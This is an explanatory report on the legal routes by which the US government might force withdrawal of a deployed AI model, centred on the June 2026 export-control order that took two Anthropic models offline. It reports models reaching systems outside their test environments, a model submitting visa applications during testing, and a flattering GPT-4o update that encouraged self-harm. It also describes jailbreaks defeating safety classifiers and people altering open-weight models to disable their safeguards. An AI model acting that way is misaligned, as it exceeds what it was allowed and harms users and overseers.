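# Can the US Government Order an American Company to Withdraw a Deployed AI Model?

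## What withdrawing a deployed model involves and what a lawful order needs

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing code, answering questions and summarizing documents, and that its developer does not sell for one regulated use. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A model is deployed once people outside the developer can use it. Withdrawing a deployed model means ending all outside access to it, and a withdrawal order is a binding government command to do so.

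No US statute plainly gives a federal agency the power to order an American company to withdraw a deployed AI model. An official who wants a dangerous model offline has to look for a power that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as controlling exports, preventing consumer fraud or responding to foreign emergencies. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, surveyed these powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* and concluded that they could not add up to a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models. That conclusion leaves open whether an agency could use them for the smaller task of taking a single model offline. In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Members of Congress have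 proposed bills that would write a power to order withdrawals into law.

### How a model reaches its users

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so who can switch it off depends on who has the weights.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send their questions over the internet. Many people use the developer's app or website. Software companies use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model, and their customers may never learn which model is answering. The developer runs both channels and can close both.

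Cloud resellers complicate a withdrawal because a second company may be running the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, offered it through two products (AWS, 2026). Amazon runs the model on its own systems in Amazon Bedrock. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, while Amazon checks customers' identities, controls their access and bills them, according to AWS's product documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* shows that control of usage limits, which matters in an emergency, is also divided, with Amazon setting them on Bedrock and Anthropic setting them on the other product.

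Anthropic can therefore stop the Claude Platform by itself, but it needs Amazon to act before Bedrock customers lose the model. In the June withdrawal, Amazon said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. According to the log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon posted its notice about four hours after Anthropic received the government's order. Withdrawing a hosted model is technically quick, even with a reseller involved.

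A reseller is a separate company, so an order addressed only to the developer does not automatically bind it. If the developer cooperates, commercial terms can bind the reseller instead. For example, Anthropic attaches extra access and safety-review policies to its most closely guarded models, and AWS (2026) told customers that these policies apply wherever the models are offered. An official who expected the developer to resist would have good reason to name the cloud companies in the order too.

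### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. These open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, are harder to withdraw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show why. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

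A developer can remove the weights from its own page, and sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they host. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, these steps are a significant barrier for casual users. A determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

The developer also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, because each owner decides whether to install a fix. When the host of a closed model fixes a fault, by contrast, every user gets the fix at once. Owners of downloaded copies can also switch off any filters that came with the model, or train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

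An order against the developer of an open-weight model could therefore block only some access to it. The order could end downloads from the official page. Further orders might reach American hosting sites and the cloud services that run the model for paying customers. Maldonado concludes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the most useful time for the government to act on such a model is before its developer publishes it.

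A hosted model could end up in the same position if someone stole its weights. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### From blocking an account to switching off the model

Officials and developers have many options short of withdrawal. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity incident response to list steps that the developer of a hosted model could take after release, from barring individual users to destroying the model. The table below arranges the main steps from mildest to strongest.

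| Measure | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking accounts | Bars known misusers by account or internet address | People who use the model through another company's app are hard to identify |
| Slowing use | Caps the number of prompts or answers per hour | Reduces the amount of misuse but leaves the dangerous ability in place |
| Disabling a capability | Filters certain requests and answers, or removes tools such as web browsing | A user may find a way around the filter |
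| Limiting access to vetted users | Keeps the model running for an approved list only | Attackers may break into an approved account |
| Returning to an earlier model | Replaces the faulty version with the previous one | Fails if the earlier version has the same fault |
| Suspension | Ends all outside access until a fix or a review | Products that depend on the model stop working |
| Permanent withdrawal | Ends all outside access for good, and may delete the weights | Customers have to move to another model |

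Blocking accounts, slowing use, disabling a capability and limiting access to vetted users are restrictions, which stop short of withdrawal. Returning to an earlier model falls between restriction and withdrawal because it ends access to the faulty version but keeps the service running. That makes it one of the least disruptive ways to take a model out of use.

Developers can combine these measures, and some do so from launch. Fable 5 uses classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, to block some material on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also offers the same model without those classifiers as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted existing customers could use when it launched in June. The classifiers cannot perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so they also block some harmless requests. AWS warns customers that Fable 5 refuses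 materially more requests than earlier Claude models, and tells them to design their software to expect refusals.

People disagree about how readily a government should go past these milder steps. Maldonado argues that officials should first tell the company about the flaw in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards. If the repair fails, officials could require extra safeguards around the specific dangerous behavior, or limit the most capable models to certain users. Maldonado thinks only a credible risk of catastrophic harm justifies a worldwide shutdown. The harm a shutdown can cause supports this argument. O'Brien and colleagues warn that switching off a model can break the products other companies have built on it, which in some industries could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three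 days, before many outside businesses had had time to depend on them.

The opposing argument is that restrictions often rely on the same safeguards whose failure caused the alarm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Anthropic has said it suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters faster than its engineers can patch them. The company considers keeping the service running for approved customers, but decides that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it removes all access.

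The case for a suspension therefore depends largely on whether anyone can show, in the time available, that a narrower fix works. If the developer can show this, there is little reason to cut off millions of people who are doing nothing wrong. If it cannot, officials may have to choose between suspending the model and leaving a known danger in place. The choice of measure also matters legally, because the power to impose one measure does not necessarily include the power to impose the others. For example, an agency with authority over who receives a technology may have no authority over how the company redesigns it.

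### Where the authority has to come from

A developer can generally switch off its own model whenever it likes, subject to its contracts. A real danger does not by itself give a government official the power to force the developer to do so. The best-known authority for this principle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel seizure case.

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union gave notice of a nationwide strike to start just after midnight on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman believed that a stoppage would immediately endanger national defense, since nearly all weapons needed steel. He reported the seizure the next morning to Congress, which took no action.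 The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued.

The Court ruled against the government. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself," and the Court found that neither authorized the seizure. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. It had described the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, as too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting the government seize businesses in labor emergencies, and had voted the idea down.

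The government's constitutional argument relied on the president's roles as head of the executive branch and commander in chief. The Court held that the power to command the military does not extend to taking private property at home to prevent a strike, and that the duty to carry out the laws does not give the president power to make them.

The principle in *Youngstown* concerns where the government's power comes from, so it applies even though Truman wanted the mills to keep working and an official here would want a model to stop. The government bypassed the Defense Production Act because it considered the Act's procedures too slow. Officials facing a dangerous model might also find the available statutes slow and be tempted to rely on urgency instead. That approach failed in *Youngstown*, although the country was at war.

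Later courts and lawyers have relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who divided presidential actions into three groups, summarized in Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)*. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority (Jackson's "zone of twilight"), and weakest when the president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. A presidential order to withdraw a model, with no statute behind it, would probably fall into the zone of twilight. Its legal basis would be weaker if Congress had considered and rejected a withdrawal power, as it did with a seizure power in 1947.

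Federal agencies have less room to act than the president because they have only the powers Congress has given them. The Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission would need a statute that authorizes it to order a withdrawal.

Even if an agency has legal authority to order a withdrawal, a judge could block the order because the agency ignored required procedures or violated the company's constitutional rights. Courts have held that source code can count as protected speech, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules against publishing encryption software for that reason, as *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts. Whether the same protection covers a model's weights is still unsettled.

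### Requests, agency orders and injunctions

The government can try to get a model withdrawn by asking the company, ordering it, or going to court. The choice determines who has to act first and who is hurt by delay.

A request has no legal force, so the company can refuse it without breaking any law. An official needs no statute to make one and can do so by telephone within the hour. Companies do not always treat requests as optional, because officials may still have ways of making a refusal uncomfortable.

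An agency order is binding if a statute supports it. The agency issues it without first asking a judge, and a company that disobeys risks whatever penalties the statute provides. A company that thinks the order is unlawful has to sue, and it will usually want to comply in the meantime.

An injunction is a court's order to do something or stop doing it. To get one, the government has to sue, identify a law that the company is breaking or is about to break, and persuade a judge. If the matter is urgent, it can ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies before the court decides the case. The model normally stays online until the judge rules.

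Companies can seek injunctions too, and the steel companies did. Their case shows that courts can take weeks to undo an unlawful order. Truman issued the order on April 8. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against it on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that injunction the same day. The U.S. Supreme Court acted faster than it usually does, hearing argument on May 12 and 13 and ruling on June 2 that the president had no power to give the order. By then the government had held the mills for almost eight weeks.

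An agency order is therefore much more useful than a right to sue when the government wants to act quickly. Even an order of doubtful legality can do most of its damage to a company before any court rules on it.

### The five tests

A clear power to order a company to withdraw a deployed model would pass all five tests below. Each test covers a different way an existing law can fall short.

1. *Does it bind a US company with no foreign link?* Several of the government's strongest economic powers depend on a foreign element. The main emergency statute, for example, covers transactions that involve a foreign country or national, and the emergency must arise at least in substantial part outside the United States.
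2. *Does it cover a general-purpose model as such?* Congress has often regulated by type of product or by use. A law about medical devices may apply to a chatbot that a company sells for diagnosing patients, yet leave out a model that can discuss medicine along with everything else.
3. *Does it reach service to users inside the United States?* A ban on exports might cut off customers in other countries while Americans carry on using the model. It ends all access only if the company cannot, or will not, separate the two groups.
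4. *Can it take effect within days?* A power is little help in an emergency if the agency must first write a new regulation or win a trial.
5. *Is its legal basis settled?* A basis is settled when the wording of the statute is plain or the courts have already upheld a similar use. Export-control law shows the problem: a commentary in War on the Rocks describes it as unsettled whether that law applies to a foreign person's use of a hosted American model.

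An order that fails the fifth test can still succeed in practice, because a company may obey it to avoid a lawsuit that would be slow, expensive or bad for its relations with the government. Officials cannot rely on the same power against a company that is willing to go to court, and a judge may suspend the order while the case continues.

### An invented test case

This hypothetical case provides a common set of facts for comparing the different legal routes. An American company releases a hosted general-purpose model on a Tuesday. It soon has 40 million users, 25 million of them in the United States. On Friday evening, government testers find that the model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks. The company disputes the finding. Officials want the model offline within 48 hours.

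The disagreement may be in good faith. Finding a weakness in software is the first step in both attacking and repairing it, so the same answer can help a criminal or a security engineer. The company might also say that other models already give the same help. Maldonado thinks the government should have to disprove such a claim before it restricts an American-hosted model, because users could otherwise switch to a model that no US authority can turn off. However, testing rival models takes time, and officials in this case have only a weekend.

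The number of users in each place matters for the third test. If an order stopped only the company's service abroad, 15 million people would lose the model and 25 million would keep it.

In the first of two variants on these facts, the model is a chatbot that encourages some of its users to harm themselves. The danger is to the company's customers, there is no foreign attacker, and there may be no threat to national security. Powers over exports and foreign emergencies fit this case poorly, while consumer protection laws fit it better.

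In the second variant, the model that helps with cyberattacks has open weights, and people have already downloaded it 200,000 times. No order to the developer can retrieve those copies. Officials could try to stop further downloads and close the cloud services that run the model, but anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer could keep using it.

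## Asking the company to withdraw the model

An official who wants a model offline within days would usually start by asking the company. A request can have a wider effect than most orders, because a willing company can end access for every user in every country. The company's engineers also know the model best and may be able to show the official that a narrower fix would work.

Whether the company agrees will depend partly on what it has already promised, and partly on what it expects the government to do next.

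### Promises made before 2026

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of that year and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies agreed to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and give outsiders a way to report weaknesses. They did not agree to withdraw a model if a danger was discovered after release. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the commitments did not detail who would hold the companies accountable.

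At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers each promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. Read broadly, this promise covers models already in use, but each developer sets its own level and judges whether a model has crossed it.

The developers' own safety frameworks are similar. The clearest promise to withdraw a model was in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would "de-deploy" a deployed model and substitute a less capable one if the model turned out to need stronger safeguards and the company could not provide adequate ones, even as a stopgap. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave itself more discretion over when to pause. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework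 focus on the safeguards a model needs before release. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

An official can quote these documents back to a company, and a company that breaks a published promise may face trouble under consumer protection or state law. But none of the promises depends on what the government finds, so a company that sincerely disagrees that its model is dangerous can keep it online without breaking any promise.

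### The June 2026 executive order and the unpublished framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, setting up a voluntary process for examining powerful models before release, described in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other "trusted partners", a term the order does not define. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days because he thought the longer review would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

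The order has no procedure for a model that the public is already using. It also leaves open what happens when government testers find a danger and the developer still wants to release the model. The Brennan Center thinks the developer could apparently do so, though it would risk legal and financial retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

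According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, before the order came out. But under section 3(c) of the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the president had little choice, because the order invokes no statute and courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory permit without one. Truman's seizure of the steel mills also lacked statutory authority, and the Supreme Court blocked it.

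The disclaimer covers only one section of the order, and section 5 preserves any authority Congress has already given each agency. So the Commerce Department did not contradict the order's wording when it used its export powers against Anthropic ten days later, reportedly after the company refused a request. Other companies could still reasonably conclude that the word "voluntary" offered them limited protection.

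The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the details of the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished in early August, but the administration declined to publish the framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on September 9 to release it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework covers models that have already been released, or whether a participating company has agreed to withdraw one on request.

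### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the companies had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached computer systems outside the test environment.

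The Accord goes further than the June order in one way that matters here, because it covers models during deployment as well as before. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls and ensures "that any issues are remediated";
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
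- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

These words come from the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes the document at length. "Remediated" is the closest the quoted text comes to withdrawal. A company could remedy a fault by taking the model offline, installing a filter or retraining the model, and the company chooses which. The government has no role in deciding when a problem is serious enough.

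Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of Congress or an agency later turning the measures into law.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by January 31 as well, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for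 external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These arrangements could still make a request more effective. Officials would know whom to call, and the company's own auditor might confirm the danger, which executives would find harder to dismiss than a government finding. The task force has also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That directive came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, as a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Earlier incident reports would give officials more time to negotiate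 before a danger became an emergency.

Amazon and Microsoft, which resell other companies' models through their cloud services, are not among the Accord's six signatories.

### Companies that pulled or held back a model without an order

Developers have given up access to models under pressure. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show that the result depends heavily on who applies the pressure and what the company stands to lose.

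OpenAI's rollback of an excessively flattering GPT-4o update is the clearest example of a company acting quickly by itself. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and users soon posted many examples on social media of the model praising foolish or harmful ideas. Late on April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours, according to its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The pressure came from users and the press, and OpenAI agreed with them about the fault. Its customers never lost the service because it had an earlier version ready.

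On October 30, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models, had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. She told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Blackburn sat on the Senate committee that oversees the technology industry, but she had no power to order Google to do so. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for software developers. It explained that people who were not developers had been using the model to ask factual questions, which was not its purpose. The removal was a small concession, since developers could still use Gemma through the API and anyone could still download the weights.

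Only the third case involved a request from the executive branch. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, 2026. After showing the government the model's capabilities, it instead began with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the change "bad news" when he announced it and attributed it to the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay lasted about 12 days.

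This case shows that a federal request can change what a leading developer does with its most important product. But OpenAI held back a model that the public had never used, so no customer's software depended on it. OpenAI had also just seen what might happen if it refused, because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department's order had taken Anthropic's newest models offline. We can't tell from this case how OpenAI would have responded without that example.

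### The government's power as a customer

The government can stop buying a company's AI services. Agencies can usually choose another supplier when a contract ends. Two statutes also let them exclude a supplier because of a supply-chain risk, which broadly means the risk that someone will tamper with a product to spy on the government or disrupt its work.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
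| Who can use it | The secretary of defense and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Most information technology that agencies buy |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main procedural steps | A risk assessment, a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notice to Congress | Notice to the supplier and 30 days to reply, a written finding, and notice to Congress; the agency can delay the supplier's notice in an urgent case |

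Both statutes control what the government buys, directly or through contractors working on its systems, but neither allows an agency to stop a company from selling to anyone else. If the Defense Department excluded the developer of a dangerous model, the model would still be available to the public.

Exclusion therefore works only as a threat, and the law also limits what officials can threaten. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group, offering one of them leniency over unrelated violations. The Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech the officials dislike. This protects AI developers only to the extent that courts treat a model's weights or answers as speech. An official can legally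 say "we think this is dangerous, please take it down," but tying the request to an unrelated contract gives the company an argument to use in court.

### The Anthropic designation

The government made threats of this kind against Anthropic in February 2026, though it wanted more access to a model rather than less. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

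The Defense Department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He told its executives that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply goods for national defense. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

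Anthropic challenged the actions in two courts because disputes under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The two courts reached conflicting results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had misused section 3252. The department was free to choose another supplier, but the ban on contractors' unrelated business went beyond the statute. The government had originally argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door after the military installed it. By the time of the ruling, it had largely abandoned that argument, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, Justice Department lawyers had also argued that models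 are too large and opaque for the government to inspect like a piece of hardware.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the parallel designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

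The rulings leave an official with some leverage, but less than the original threat suggested. The appeals court has allowed the government to exclude an American AI developer from its own purchases. The ban on contractors, which Lin found unlawful, was more frightening because many large companies do some defense work and would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic did not give in, and neither statute stopped it from selling Claude to the public.

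Hegseth's threats also hurt the government in court. Lin reasoned that the Defense Production Act applies to companies essential to national security, so proposing to use it undercut the claim that Anthropic was a danger. Emails showing that the department was still pursuing a contract after the designation further weakened the government's case. What an official says while making a request may later help a judge decide whether a formal order was honest. Officials therefore have good reason to make the request in writing and limit it to the danger.

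### Flexible cooperation or licensing without rules

Supporters of the voluntary approach think it suits a technology that changes faster than regulations can. Agencies and developers can share secret information about software weaknesses and adjust a release within days. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access could help the government catch dangers before the public is exposed to them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said after the Accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Just Security is more suspicious of the companies' motives but agrees that they have reasons to cooperate, since a leading developer gains status as a trusted partner and helps write rules that its smaller competitors will have to follow.

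Critics from different political camps call the result a licensing system without published rules. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that no company knows what it must do to get approval, and that the administration does not seem to know either. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a system of case-by-case interventions in which companies have to deal with personalities and politics as well as policy. It also reports a clash between the treasury secretary and the national cyber director over who should lead. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but worries that the same informal power would let a president secretly delay a critic's model and approve a friend's.

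Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how a voluntary process can become nearly compulsory. The tests are classified, so a developer must take part to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which makes participation commercially valuable. Reddy also considers whether a developer might decline and bet that the government would not escalate, but finds this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

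The critics better describe how new models were released in the summer of 2026. OpenAI asked the government for approval and launched only after getting it. "Licensing" fits models already on the market less well, because an agency can revoke a license and no public part of the voluntary system lets an official revoke anything. When the government wanted Anthropic's models offline, it had to use export controls.

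A company can generally challenge an agency's final decision in court, but if it agrees to an informal request by telephone, there may be no decision to challenge. Both the company and the public might want the safeguard of court review. Some companies may therefore prefer a binding order, which would also help them explain to angry customers why the service had stopped.

### How a refusal shows itself

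Companies rarely refuse an official's request outright. Anthropic and the Defense Department exchanged emails and draft contract terms for almost three months before the company publicly refused. Anthropic had conceded most points by then, so the negotiation could have looked like progress even though the two sides still disagreed on the most important terms.

Over a weekend, the same pattern would play out in hours. The company might ask for the test results, which is reasonable, and then for time to reproduce them. It might offer a new filter, or remove the model from its website but leave the API running, much as Google did with Gemma. Each response could be sincere, and some could solve the problem, so the official needs a way to tell a useful counteroffer from a delay.

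The simplest way is to ask the company for specific commitments by a set hour: when outside access will end, which channels and resellers that includes, and who will confirm it. If the company proposes a narrower fix, government testers can try to break it before the deadline. A company that will neither name a time nor offer a fix to test has in effect refused. Agency lawyers should prepare a binding order from the start, so that a weekend spent negotiating doesn't delay the order if the request fails.

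### A request in the test case

In the invented case, officials have 48 hours to end access to the hosted model that helps with cyberattacks. A request does well on the practical tests. It can cover a general-purpose model from a company with no foreign links, and it can end access for users in the United States and abroad. If the company agrees, the model could be offline the same night. Asking politely raises no serious legal question, but the request binds nobody, and this company already thinks the government is wrong.

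The Accord would help a little if the company had signed it. Cyberattacks are among the dangers its controls are supposed to monitor, so officials could ask the company's safety team and outside auditor to examine the finding. Until both exist, officials would be relying on the judgment of executives who have just launched the product. The company would most likely offer a restriction, such as blocking certain requests or limiting the model to vetted customers. Officials should accept it if their testers cannot get past it by Saturday night. If the testers can, or if the company has offered nothing by then, the request has failed and there is about a day left for a binding order.

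Persuasion is more likely to work in the case of the chatbot that encourages self-harm. The public can read and understand the conversations that serve as evidence, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that a company may act within days once such conversations become known. If the company has a safer earlier version, it can restore it and keep its customers. The federal process is less useful here because the June order deals with cyber capabilities and the dangers named in the Accord are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

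For the open-weight model, officials would have to ask the developer, the websites that host the weights and the cloud services that run the model. Any of them might agree, since hosting one more model is worth little to a large platform. Their agreement would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

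## Using export controls, as in the June 2026 order to Anthropic

If a company refuses a request, an official's fastest binding tool is probably a license requirement under export-control law. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by letter, without writing a regulation or going to court. It sent such a letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, and within about five hours the company had taken Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Commerce had told Anthropic only to stop serving foreigners without a license, but Americans lost the models too because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American.

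### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Officials were already uneasy about the Mythos family. Since April, Anthropic had been sharing an earlier Mythos model with selected organizations to help them find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 additional organizations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

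Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call he had scheduled with White House officials for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that the cyber abilities of other companies' leading models worried him too. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

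There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

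Both sides agree that the government made a request before issuing the order, that Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and that the models stayed online past the deadline. They disagree about how much time and information Anthropic had. If it had several hours and a clear description of the problem, it is fair to say that it "refused". The company could hardly have built and tested a fix in 90 minutes, though it could have paused the models while it worked on one.

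The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

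### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on Sunday asking the government to lift the restrictions. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16, but the two sides soon resumed them.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order, in effect replacing the suspension of Mythos 5 with access for vetted users only. Anthropic could now provide the model without a license to approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The approved list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department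 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5, but it continued to consult the government about which other organizations should get the model.

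### The evidence and the fix

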